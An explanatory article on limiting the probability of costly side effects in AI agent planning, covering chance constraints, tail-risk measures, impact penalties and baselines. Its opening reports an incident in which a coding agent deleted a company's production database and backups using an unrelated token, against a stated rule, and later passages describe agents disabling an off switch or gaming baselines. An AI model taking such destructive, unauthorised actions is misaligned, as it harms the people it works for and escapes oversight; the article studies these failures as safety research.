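# Bounding the probability of costly side effects in AI agent planning

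## What bounding the probability of a costly side effect means

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and calling online services. Side effects are changes it makes that the task did not call for, and only the harmful ones matter here. Bounding the probability of a costly side effect means choosing the agent's actions so that the chance of doing more than a fixed amount of harm in one run of the task stays below a fixed limit. The methods for this come from finance, operations research and robotics, and researchers are now adapting them to agents built on large language models.

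### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' real data, and the backups in a single call to the cloud provider Railway.

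Most of the public detail about the run comes from Jer Crane, the company's founder and an interested party, in his X post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. This required an API token, a string that works as a password between programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. Because Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, the deletion erased the backups too.

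Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered, apparently because they describe different points in the recovery. Crane wrote his post a little over 30 hours after the deletion. By then the company had restored a three-month-old backup and was reconstructing the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while rental customers stood at counters where nobody had a record of them. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* describes this stage, with a partial backup in place and large gaps in the data. Techzine goes further and reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data.

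Railway then found the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a message from Crane, dated 27 April, that Railway had recovered it, and describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer is back up with all its data. It adds that Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the interface. Information Age also reports the recovery, as does the AI Incident Database, a public register that lists the case as incident 1469. The data was therefore probably recovered in full or nearly in full after some days of disruption, although the claim that all of it came back is Railway's, and Crane's message gives no amount.

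The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. They agree that the deletion request was valid, that Railway's system executed it at once, and that the customer had no way to undo it. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours before making them final, and the company has since added the same delay to its API.

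Crane says his project's configuration contained explicit safety rules, and the one in his post forbids destructive commands unless the user asks for them. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, use the case to distinguish an instruction from a boundary. The agent had reportedly received an instruction to leave production alone, but nothing technical stopped it from doing otherwise.

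### Why a low average is little comfort

Crane gives no count of the runs that went well before this one, so the figures here are invented. Suppose agent A does nothing harmful in 9,999 runs out of 10,000, and in the remaining run destroys a database at a cost of $1,000,000. Its average cost is $100 a run. Agent B leaves a small mess every run that takes $100 of working time to clean up, so its average cost is also $100. A planner that compares only average costs would rank the two equally, and would pick A if B's mess cost $101.

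That is the right choice for some people. An insurer covering thousands of companies pays out close to the average, regardless of which clients have losses. A small business with one database can't rely on the average, and it can't assume that an insurer will cover its loss. Leung and colleagues argue that the organisation bears the loss unless it can show that the agent had an enforceable boundary, reconstruct what the agent did, and match the result to cover it actually bought.

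*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that a cap on average cost can still allow large costs. The paper is about fine-tuning (the further training of a finished language model), but the argument holds for any cost that cannot fall below zero. Suppose the average cost is capped at m, and L is a larger amount that nobody wants to exceed. For any probability p where p × L is less than m, the cost could be slightly more than L with probability p and zero otherwise. The average would stay within the cap, and the chance of exceeding L would be p.

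If m is $100 and L is $10,000, p can be anything below 1%. An agent can therefore keep its average cost within a $100 cap and still have almost a 1% chance of losing more than $10,000 on each run.

Capping the average cost does limit the chance of a large one. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative cost reaches L is at most the average divided by L, which here is 1%. But to push the chance down to one in 100,000 through the average alone, the cap would have to drop to ten cents a run. That would rule out agent B, which costs $100 at worst, along with most agents that ever leave anything for a person to clean up.

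### The terms

A plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance. Agents seldom follow only a plan, because the result of one step changes what the next should be. The mathematics therefore uses a policy, written π, which is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model together with its instructions and tools.

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. A state describes how things stand, such as which files exist and which credentials work. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This assumption is hard to satisfy in a software system unless the state includes everything relevant, such as the fact that a token on disk can delete volumes. A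 rollout is one pass through the process from start to finish, real or simulated. *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitoring method for language-model agents, uses nearly the same model of states, actions, chance transitions and runs.

The same agent given the same task can behave well on one run and badly on another, because the environment can respond in more than one way and the language model usually picks its output partly at random.

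Three quantities then carry the rest of the subject:

- The cost, C, is the total harm from side effects over one run, as a single number. If step t does harm c(t), then C is the sum of c(t) over all the steps. In the PocketOS run nearly all of it came from one step.
- The cost limit, L, is the largest total cost that the people responsible regard as acceptable in one run.
- The threshold, δ, is the largest probability they will accept of C going above L.

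C is a random variable, so it has a distribution before the run and a value only afterwards. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) uses a similar setup for language-model agents, in which a policy generates a trace of states and the trace has a cumulative safety cost. The value can be hard to determine even after the run. For PocketOS, C looked like three months of lost bookings on the Saturday, but by the Monday it looked more like a weekend of outage and emergency manual work.

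### The two formulations

One approach charges the planner for variation:

minimise E[C] + λ Var(C)

E[C] is the average cost under the policy. Var(C), the variance, is the average squared distance of the cost from that average, so one enormous loss among thousands of harmless runs raises it a great deal. λ sets how much variance counts in the score. At λ = 0 the two invented agents tie. Agent A's variance is close to 100 million (in squared dollars) and agent B's is zero, so even a λ of one millionth adds about $100 to A's score and nothing to B's. The planner then prefers B because its score is about $100, compared with about $200 for A.

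The other approach draws a line:

do the task as well as possible, subject to P(C > L) ≤ δ

This requirement is a chance constraint. With L at $10,000 and δ at one in 100,000, agent A fails because it exceeds the limit once in 10,000 runs, while agent B passes. With a looser δ of one in 1,000, both pass. A would then pass even if its rare disaster cost $100 million. The tail average (the mean cost over the worst outcomes) helps to account for the size of such losses.

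A practical advantage of the chance constraint is that managers can understand it. People can debate a limit such as "no more than one run in 100,000 may cost over $10,000" and later check whether it was met, which is hard to do with a λ of one millionth. But δ applies to a single run, so the chance of at least one disaster grows with the number of runs. If agent A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster on each run, its chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent runs is about 63%.

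Under the first formula, no policy can beat doing nothing, because an agent that does nothing causes no side effects and its cost has a mean and variance of zero. The planner therefore has to choose among policies that finish the task, or subtract the value of the finished work from the total cost. *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Sodhani, 2018) describes the same problem for a robot that is penalized whenever it affects its surroundings. Every action affects something, so a heavy enough penalty leaves the robot useless. The summary's remedy is a budget for impact, which is similar to a cost limit.

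The chance-constrained formulation includes the task in its objective from the start. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) gives one for language-model agents that can launch further agents. The policy maximises expected task value, minus penalties for computation and delay, while keeping the probability of any catastrophe in the whole episode at or below δ. This version has no separate L and classifies each event as either a catastrophe or not. The paper describes the constraint as hard to check while the agents are running, and substitutes a stricter condition that software can enforce at each step.

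In both formulations, the averages and probabilities are calculated from a model of the world, and the PocketOS incident illustrates why that model's accuracy matters. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it generated text stating that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. An explanation generated afterward is weak evidence of what led to the action. But a planner that was nearly certain the deletion would affect only staging would have put the probability of a large cost near zero, found the chance constraint satisfied, and sent the same request.

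### Where the two ideas come from

The variance penalty goes back to Harry Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952). Sensible investors don't put all their money into the most promising security, as they should if they cared only about expected return. Markowitz proposed treating expected return as good and variance of return as bad, and trading one against the other. Replacing return with harm gives the first formula above.

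Chance constraints come from industrial planning. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper named and described the method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), after working with Gifford Symonds on scheduling heating oil, for which demand depends on the weather. Since a refiner can't guarantee enough oil for every conceivable cold spell, it can instead look for the cheapest schedule that meets demand with a stated probability.

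Roboticists adopted the idea because a robot never knows exactly where it is. In *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles* (2011), Lars Blackmore, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams looked for the best path that keeps the probability of a collision below a set limit. This probability is comparatively easy to bound for robots, because the designer can list the obstacles on a map and engineers can measure the distribution of sensor errors.

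The concern with side effects themselves comes separately from AI safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, treats negative side effects as one of two broad ways designers end up with a wrong objective function, the formula that defines what a system pursues. Sodhani illustrates the problem with a robot that has to move boxes between rooms and finds a vase in its path. The objective covers the boxes but not the vase, so the robot incurs no penalty for knocking it over. PocketOS fits this pattern only partly, because the agent there ran a destructive command despite a rule against them.

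Researchers have since combined these lines of work. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers commonly model safety at the planning stage as a constrained MDP, which is an MDP with a limit on cost. The standard limit applies to the expected cost, so it has the weakness of averages. Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint instead for that reason, but their work doesn't involve agent planning. They limit the share of safety examples on which further training makes a model markedly worse.

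To apply either formula to a real agent, somebody must first put costs on a single scale so that the planner can weigh a deleted volume against an unfinished task. Sodhani notes that this is hard even for a single fixed task. Somebody must then choose whether to limit the average cost, its variance, the probability that it exceeds L, or the tail. Only then can the planner search for a policy that respects the limit. The plan needs a margin because the planner's costs and probabilities will be partly wrong, and because the user cannot undo some actions, such as a deletion through Railway's old API. Finally, somebody has to run the agent many times and count how often the cost exceeds L.

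## Deciding what counts as a side effect and what it costs

A planner can calculate the cost C only after someone decides which changes count as harm and assigns a number to each. People can list the harms and set the numbers by hand, or have the agent learn the numbers from human feedback. They can also count what the agent changed or what it stopped others from doing, or use a general measure of how far an action closes off future possibilities. Whichever method they choose, a bound on C covers only the harm that C includes.

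### Pricing a list by hand

The most direct method is to list the outcomes to avoid and give each a price. A list for a coding agent might price deleting a customer database at $1,000,000, an hour of downtime at $500 and leaving stray files behind at $20. The harm c(t) of a step is then the total price of the listed outcomes it causes.

Some outcomes are bad enough that people would rather forbid them than assign them a penalty. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz et al. (2022) study planners that must keep a given statement, the "avoid condition", false throughout the plan. For a coding agent, the statement could be "the production volume no longer exists". Their planner also learns from its search which states lead unavoidably to the forbidden condition, so it can abandon those branches early.

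Designers don't have to list every side effect in advance. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), describes a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent first plans as if it may not change any feature it is unsure about. If it finds a way to do the task, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks a person which features it may change and plans again. In a later version, the agent stops work if the side effects are unavoidable.

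Lists usually fail by omission, because a side effect that isn't listed carries no penalty. A penalty can also be based on a mistake. Someone who believed that PocketOS's backups were stored separately would have counted the deletion of its database as a few hours of restoration work. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, accept that explicit lists can be enough for an agent with a narrow job, but expect them to scale badly because they require so much human input. Prohibitions are also rigid. A robot that must never make its starting state unreachable can't make an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible.

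### Learning the costs from feedback

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, start from an agent that can do its task but knows nothing about its side effects. The agent gathers information about harm from human feedback or its own exploration, and turns that information into a penalty function. It then plans with the task ranked strictly ahead of the side effects:

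1. Find V*, the best expected value the agent can get from the task alone.
2. Take from the user a slack ζ, the most task value they are willing to lose.
3. Among the policies worth at least V* − ζ, pick the one with the smallest expected penalty.

Suppose a robot can push a box straight across a rug in 10 moves, dirtying the rug, or go around it in 14. The detour takes four extra moves, so the robot goes around if its slack is five moves but crosses the rug if its slack is three.

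The method is therefore a poor basis for bounding harm, because the slack limits the loss to the task but not the harm, the reverse of a chance constraint. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues call the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm for this reason. The method seems to work for milder harm. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, a short version of the paper, reports success in three test domains. But Saisubramanian and colleagues also found that different forms of feedback introduce different biases into what the agent identifies as a side effect.

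Penalizing each action separately also misses harm that builds up over a run. A coding agent that sends one test email to a customer does almost no harm, but sending 5,000 causes an incident, even though each email is the same action. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) therefore predicts severity from the trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in a run. In its example, a passenger in a self-driving car that speeds through puddles may tolerate an occasional splash, but not the repeated soaking of pedestrians.

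Their method starts with complete runs that someone, typically a person, has labelled as causing no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. From these runs the software learns a finite state controller, a small machine with a fixed number of memory nodes. The controller moves between nodes as the run unfolds and outputs a severity category at the end. Its current node is a compressed record of the past, such as roughly how much of the rug is already dirty. The planner treats the node as part of the state, so it can use ordinary MDP methods even though the harm depends on history. It then maximises task value under a slack ζ and a separate cap α for each category of harm:

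Σ γᵗ × P(the run ends at step t in category c) ≤ α for category c

Each run ends in one category, so this is close to a chance constraint with α in place of δ. It is looser because the discount γ gives later outcomes less weight. With γ = 0.99, a severe outcome at step 50 has a weight of about 0.6.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on two simulated grids of 15 by 15 squares. In the box-pushing test, dirtying up to a quarter of the rug counted as a mild side effect, and dirtying more counted as severe. After training on 75 labelled runs, a controller with eight nodes classified 91% of 305 unseen runs correctly, compared with 67% for one with four nodes. The team simulated each planner 10,000 times. A robot that ignored side effects caused severe ones in 95% of runs, and the older slack method did about as badly in nearly every setting. With both caps at zero, the new planner found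 no acceptable plan when the slack was 15% of the task's value, but it caused no side effects at 20% or 25%. In the driving test, it caused none even at 15%, while the slack method caused severe ones in 99% of runs at that setting.

Part of this gap arises because the slack method limits each state to an allowance of (1 − γ) × ζ, which is 0.05 when ζ is 5 and γ is 0.99. Wrapping the box in a protective sheet costs 5, which equals the total slack but is a hundred times the allowance for any one state. In two small test grids, the slack method failed to protect the rug even with a perfect model of the side effects, while the new planner wrapped the box. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein helped design both methods, so this criticism comes partly from the slack method's own designers.

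The new planner sometimes exceeded its caps. In a simpler driving test, where harm depended only on single actions, it caused a side effect in 5 of 10,000 runs even though the cap was zero. This is probably because the learned controller is only approximately correct, and a planner has to allow for such errors.

Learning from feedback works best for harm that is frequent and minor. A simulator can quickly produce 75 runs with a rug in them, but nobody can collect 75 examples of an agent deleting a production database. A model trained without examples of deletions has little basis for predicting how severe one would be, although a language model acting as judge may partly make up for the missing data.

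### Counting what changes and what others can no longer do

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) uses symbolic planning, which describes a state as a list of facts that are true or false. The simplest measure of side effects is then the number of facts that a plan changes without the goal requiring it. This measure doesn't require deciding how bad each change is, but it counts breaking a vase the same as moving it.

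Their alternative is to count the goals that other agents could reach before the plan but not after it. In the example, a robot truck crosses a grid to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares on the way, and if it picks them well, the beaver can still get to the tree and the raccoon to the fountain. An earlier version by Klassen and McIlraith, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, notes that saving all three goals would take four cleaned squares.

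The score of a plan is a weighted count:

score = Σ w(G, i) × [1 if agent i can no longer reach goal G, otherwise 0]

When every weight is 1, the direct route scores 3 and the route with cleaning scores 1. A weight can represent importance, or the probability that agent i will act next and pursue G. If the weights are probabilities, the score is the probability that the truck has ruined the next agent's goal, and a planner could compare that score directly with a threshold δ.

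To find the best plan, the software extends the planning problem past the truck's arrival. For each goal on the list, the plan must either continue with moves that take the animal there or incur a penalty equal to that goal's weight. The complete plan with the lowest total penalty keeps the most valuable set of goals reachable.

In the truck problem, an ordinary planner took half a second, changed 17 facts that weren't part of the goal and blocked all three goals. Minimising changed facts reduced the count to 13 but still blocked all three. Minimising blocked goals left one blocked but took 38 seconds. In another test problem, the plan with the fewest changed facts blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. On this small set of problems, the number of changed facts was a poor guide to harm.

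Klassen and colleagues also count as side effects cases where an agent can still reach its goal but no longer by the route it would have taken. PocketOS had this problem while reconstructing its bookings from other records.

The weak point is that somebody has to list the other agents' goals. Klassen and colleagues concede that a robot protecting the listed goals could do more damage to unlisted ones. Their score also checks the world only at the end of the plan. Klassen and McIlraith give the example of someone who leaves the house door open for a whole shopping trip and locks it on return. The final state is fine, but a burglar could have walked in at any time during the trip. To address this, they add up the changes after every step of the plan.

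### Measuring impact without a list

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation do away with the list of goals. Both subtract a penalty from the task reward at each step:

reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how much the agent has changed what is possible, β is the weight given to that change, and the baseline is the state of the world used for comparison.

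For relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues define R(x; y) as how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is the average of γᴺ under the best policy, where N is the number of steps the trip takes. With γ at 0.99, R is 1 for the state the agent is already in, about 0.90 for a state ten certain steps away and 0 for one it can never reach. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states, with gains ignored:

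d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

If there are 100 states, γ is 1, and an action makes 40 reachable states permanently unreachable, the penalty is 0.4 before multiplying by β.

The average matters because a simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues show the effect with a robot that must move a box out of its way. Pushing the box to the right leaves it movable, while pushing it down jams it in a corner for good, but neither push lets the robot restore the exact starting position. The robot jammed the box in the corner under the simpler measure with every baseline they tried, but took the longer, safer path under relative reachability.

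Attainable utility preservation (AUP) asks how well the agent could still do other jobs. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for a different job. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn on job i if it took action a in state s and acted as well as possible from then on. Writing ∅ for doing nothing:

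penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − β × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

The division removes the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary rewards at random, with no information about what people value, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Their explanation is that unrelated jobs tend to depend on the same things. For example, a factory robot that breaks a machine gets worse at making every product that needs the machine.

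AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so it can penalise an agent for disabling its own off switch. An agent that disables the switch can still do every job, so its scores are higher than if it had been shut down. If only losses counted, the agent would incur no penalty for disabling the switch. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making useful changes.

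Setting β takes trial and error. In Turner's experiments, an agent with β above 1 never reached the goal, because doing so ended the run and removed the chance of doing any other job. Designers can start with a high β and lower it until the agent gets its work done. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the weight while the agent is running, using conformal methods (statistical techniques that set a cut-off from observed errors). This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but not on the cost of any particular run.

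### Choosing the baseline

Measuring side effects against the obvious baseline, the world as it was before the agent began, can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't restore the starting state and is penalized. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. Similarly, if customers add bookings while an agent works on their database, the agent could score better by blocking the bookings.

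An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing. The customer eats the sushi in both versions, so there is nothing to penalise. But when the task is to prevent something, this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the inaction version, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Agents with the discounted form of relative reachability collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An agent rewarded for rescuing a file could likewise restore it, collect the reward and delete it again.

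Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to deal with this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything that has happened so far. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability and attainable utility both performed well with this baseline on the sushi, vase and box problems.

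Delayed harm can still go unpenalized. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating what follows from both the actual and baseline states if the agent does nothing more, then comparing the two futures. The fix makes a large difference in Turner's off-switch test. With γ at 0.996, the calculated penalty for disabling the switch is 1 when the comparison covers a single step, and 250 when disabling the switch is compared with being shut down. The version of AUP that looked only one step ahead failed the test.

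Doing nothing can also be a bad standard. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, which would spill any coffee in the car, so a driving agent would incur no penalty for spilling it. Similarly, a coding agent halfway through a database migration may incur no penalty for corrupting the data if stopping there would corrupt it anyway.

These measures are also far from practical use. The exact form of relative reachability requires a reachability value for every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is intractable beyond small grid worlds. Both measures depend only on the agent's own abilities. Klassen and colleagues point out, for example, that a tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still reach it, but shorter agents can't. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues add effects on others to the agent's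 reward, again in grid worlds.

### One scale or separate limits

An impact measure produces a number such as 0.4, which nobody can compare with a cost limit of $10,000. Hand-written lists of side effects have the same problem when they include different kinds of harm.

Money is the usual common scale for different harms. The price of lost data is roughly the cost of re-creating it plus the business lost in the meantime, or the value of the data if nobody can re-create it. Injury is harder to price, but safety regulators do it by taking what people will pay for a small reduction in the risk of death and scaling that up to one whole life. Once every harm has a price in dollars, C is the sum of those prices.

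A drawback of summing costs is that it allows trades between harms. If a serious injury is listed at $1,000,000, the planner treats injuring someone as equally bad as losing a $1,000,000 database. If the correct figure is ten times higher, the planner will accept injuries to save data, and the error won't be visible in the total.

The alternative is a separate limit and threshold for each sort of harm:

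P(C_k > L_k) ≤ δ_k for each harm k

Srivastava and colleagues similarly set separate caps for mild and severe side effects. The chance of breaking at least one limit is no more than the sum of the δ_k, so separate thresholds still give an overall bound. If δ is 1 in 1,000 for money, 1 in 10,000 for data and 1 in 1,000,000 for injury, the chance of breaking any limit is at most about 0.11%.

With separate limits, a run can stay just under every one and still do a lot of harm in total. Each extra limit also rules out more plans, until there may be none left. A sensible compromise is to measure losses that money can repair on one scale and keep separate limits for injury and for data that nobody can re-create.

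## Choosing the quantity to limit: average, variance, probability or tail

Once every harm is measured on one scale, a planner can limit the average of the cost C, its variance, the probability that it exceeds L, or its tail. These choices can lead to different plans even when the planner knows every probability exactly.

### Three plans for the same task

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company's shared storage, and the company measures side effects in hours of lost work. The cost limit L is 10 hours and the threshold δ is 1%. The agent has three plans, all of which free the same amount of space:

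- Plan A deletes every volume that looks unused. There is a 0.5% chance that one of them is in use, which costs the company 1,000 hours. Otherwise the plan costs nothing.
- Plan B deletes temporary files. There is a 5% chance that a team needs them and spends 20 hours rebuilding them. Otherwise it costs nothing.
- Plan C moves old files to an archive and locks the storage while it works. This always costs 6 hours.

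| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost (hours) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Variance (hours squared) | 4,975 | 19 | 0 |
| Chance of costing over 10 hours | 0.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Value at risk at 1% (hours) | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| Average over the worst 1% (hours) | 500 | 20 | 6 |

A planner that minimises the average picks B. An expected-cost constraint of 10 hours wouldn't change this, because all three plans satisfy it.

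With a variance penalty, the scores are 5 + 4,975λ for A, 1 + 19λ for B and 6 for C. B has the lowest score until λ reaches about 0.26, and C has the lowest after that, so A is never chosen. However, the company can't work out from a limit of 10 hours or a threshold of 1% whether to set λ above or below 0.26.

Under the chance constraint, B fails because it exceeds 10 hours in 5% of runs. A and C both pass. Since they do the task equally well, a planner would probably break the tie by average cost and pick A, which risks 1,000 hours, over C, which risks 20. The size of A's loss affects only the tie-break, which would favour C if that loss exceeded 1,200 hours. The result also depends on δ, since A would fail if δ were 0.4%.

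The tail average is 500 hours for A, 20 for B and 6 for C. If the company limits this average to 10 hours, only C qualifies.

### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the cost that a run exceeds with probability no greater than δ. More exactly:

VaR(C) = the smallest z for which P(C > z) ≤ δ

Plan A causes a loss in only 0.5% of runs, which is below 1%, so its value at risk is zero. Plan B causes a loss of at least 20 hours in 5% of runs, which is above 1%, so its value at risk is 20 hours.

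Limiting value at risk to L is the same as imposing the chance constraint P(C > L) ≤ δ, because VaR(C) is the smallest z for which P(C > z) ≤ δ. If VaR(C) ≤ L, then P(C > L) ≤ P(C > VaR(C)) ≤ δ. Conversely, if P(C > L) ≤ δ, then L meets the condition on z, so the smallest such z, VaR(C), is at most L.

Value at risk, like a chance constraint, does not account for the size of rare losses. Banks used it for years to assess market risk. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value at risk with the tail average in its guidelines.

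### The tail average

The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean cost over the worst fraction δ of outcomes. For Plan A, the worst 1% consists of the 0.5% of runs that lose 1,000 hours and another 0.5% that lose none, so the average is 500 hours.

This calculation has to count only some of the zero-cost runs in the tail. Simpler definitions give the wrong answer here. Averaging only the runs that cost more than the value at risk gives 1,000 hours, and averaging all the runs that cost at least the value at risk gives 5. Distributions like this one, where individual values have positive probability, are common when a planner works from a list of scenarios or a finite number of rollouts. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) covers them.

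Their earlier paper, *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), introduced a technique that finds the value at risk and minimises the tail average together. It uses this formula:

CVaR(C) = min over η of { η + (1/δ) × E[max(C − η, 0)] }

Here η is a trial cut-off. The formula takes the cut-off and adds the average excess above it, scaled up by 1/δ because the excess belongs to only a fraction δ of outcomes. With δ at 1%, the expression works out as follows for cut-offs within each plan's range of costs:

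- For Plan A it is η + 100 × 0.005 × (1,000 − η), which simplifies to 500 + 0.5η. The minimum is 500, at η = 0.
- For Plan B it is η + 100 × 0.05 × (20 − η), which simplifies to 100 − 4η. The minimum is 20, at η = 20.

In both cases the best η is the value at risk. A planner can therefore optimise η along with its other variables, which in many problems reduces the search to linear programming, a standard and fast method.

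Keeping the tail average at or below L guarantees the chance constraint. The average of the worst 1% of costs can't be lower than the smallest cost among them, so the value at risk is at most L as well. The reverse doesn't hold, since Plan A has a value at risk of zero but a tail average of 500.

The stricter limit also rejects some plans that look harmless. A plan that causes a 12-hour loss in 0.9% of runs and no loss otherwise satisfies the chance constraint, and its worst loss exceeds the 10-hour limit by only 2 hours. But the stricter limit rejects it because its tail average is 10.8 hours.

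The tail average is also hard to estimate from a few runs. The usual estimate from n rollouts is the mean cost of the worst δ × n of them, which is a single run when n is 100 and δ is 1%. There is a 61% chance that none of 100 rollouts of Plan A hits the disaster, in which case the estimated tail average is zero.

The choice of measure hardly matters for some distributions. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that working with the tail average, value at risk or minimum variance is equivalent for portfolios with normally distributed losses. But the harm from an agent's side effects is rarely close to normally distributed, since most runs cause little or none and a few cause a great deal.

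### Axioms for a measure of risk

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, approach the choice by listing properties that any sensible measure should have. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes a robot's owner pay a deposit before the robot runs. The deposit, ρ(C), has to cover the robot's possible costs to the agency's satisfaction, and how cautious the agency is determines its size. Costs are in money. For two costs C and D, the deposit should satisfy six axioms:

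- Monotonicity: if C is no greater than D in every outcome, then ρ(C) ≤ ρ(D).
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost k adds exactly k to the deposit, so ρ(C + k) = ρ(C) + k.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by a number b multiplies the deposit by b.
- Subadditivity: ρ(C + D) ≤ ρ(C) + ρ(D), so covering two risks together never takes more than covering them separately.
- Comonotone additivity: if C and D always rise and fall together, combining them saves nothing, and ρ(C + D) = ρ(C) + ρ(D).
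- Law invariance: two costs with the same probability distribution need the same deposit.

The tail average, the plain average and the worst-case cost satisfy all six properties. Value at risk fails subadditivity. The mean plus a variance penalty fails most of them, including monotonicity, because it can rate a plan as riskier than another even when the first never costs more and sometimes costs less. Majumdar and Pavone say it satisfies only law invariance, but they seem to be mistaken. It also satisfies translation invariance, because adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

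Plan A shows why subadditivity matters for agents. If the agent runs Plan A on three independent storage systems, the value at risk of each run is zero, so the separate values add up to zero. But the chance of at least one disaster is about 1.5%, which is over the 1% threshold, so the value at risk of the total is 1,000 hours. A company that checked each run separately would approve all three and exceed its limit for the day. The tail average doesn't have this problem. For the three runs together, it is about 1,007 hours, well below the 1,500 hours from adding the separate tail averages.

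Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every measure satisfying all six axioms is a weighted mix of tail averages taken over different fractions of outcomes. When the fraction is 100%, the tail average is the plain average, and as the fraction shrinks towards zero, it becomes the worst case. In the storage example, a planner that minimises the tail average picks B if the fraction is above about 17% and C if it is below. The axioms rule out value at risk, but they don't determine whether the company should prefer B or C, because the tail average satisfies them at any of these fractions.

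The axiom of positive homogeneity is also open to dispute. Majumdar and Pavone justify it as a change of units, like converting dollars to cents, but a real loss that is 100 times larger can be more than 100 times as bad, for example if it puts a small company out of business. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a broader class, the convex risk measures, that need not satisfy this axiom. Alternatively, a designer can keep the axiom and include the extra harm in C, but then C no longer measures only money.

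Majumdar and Pavone themselves have doubts about subadditivity and comonotone additivity. Both properties concern the benefit of spreading risk, which is hard to interpret when a robot can't do the parts of a task separately. They give the example of a humanoid robot whose cost combines how far its torso leans and how far its gaze drifts from a target.

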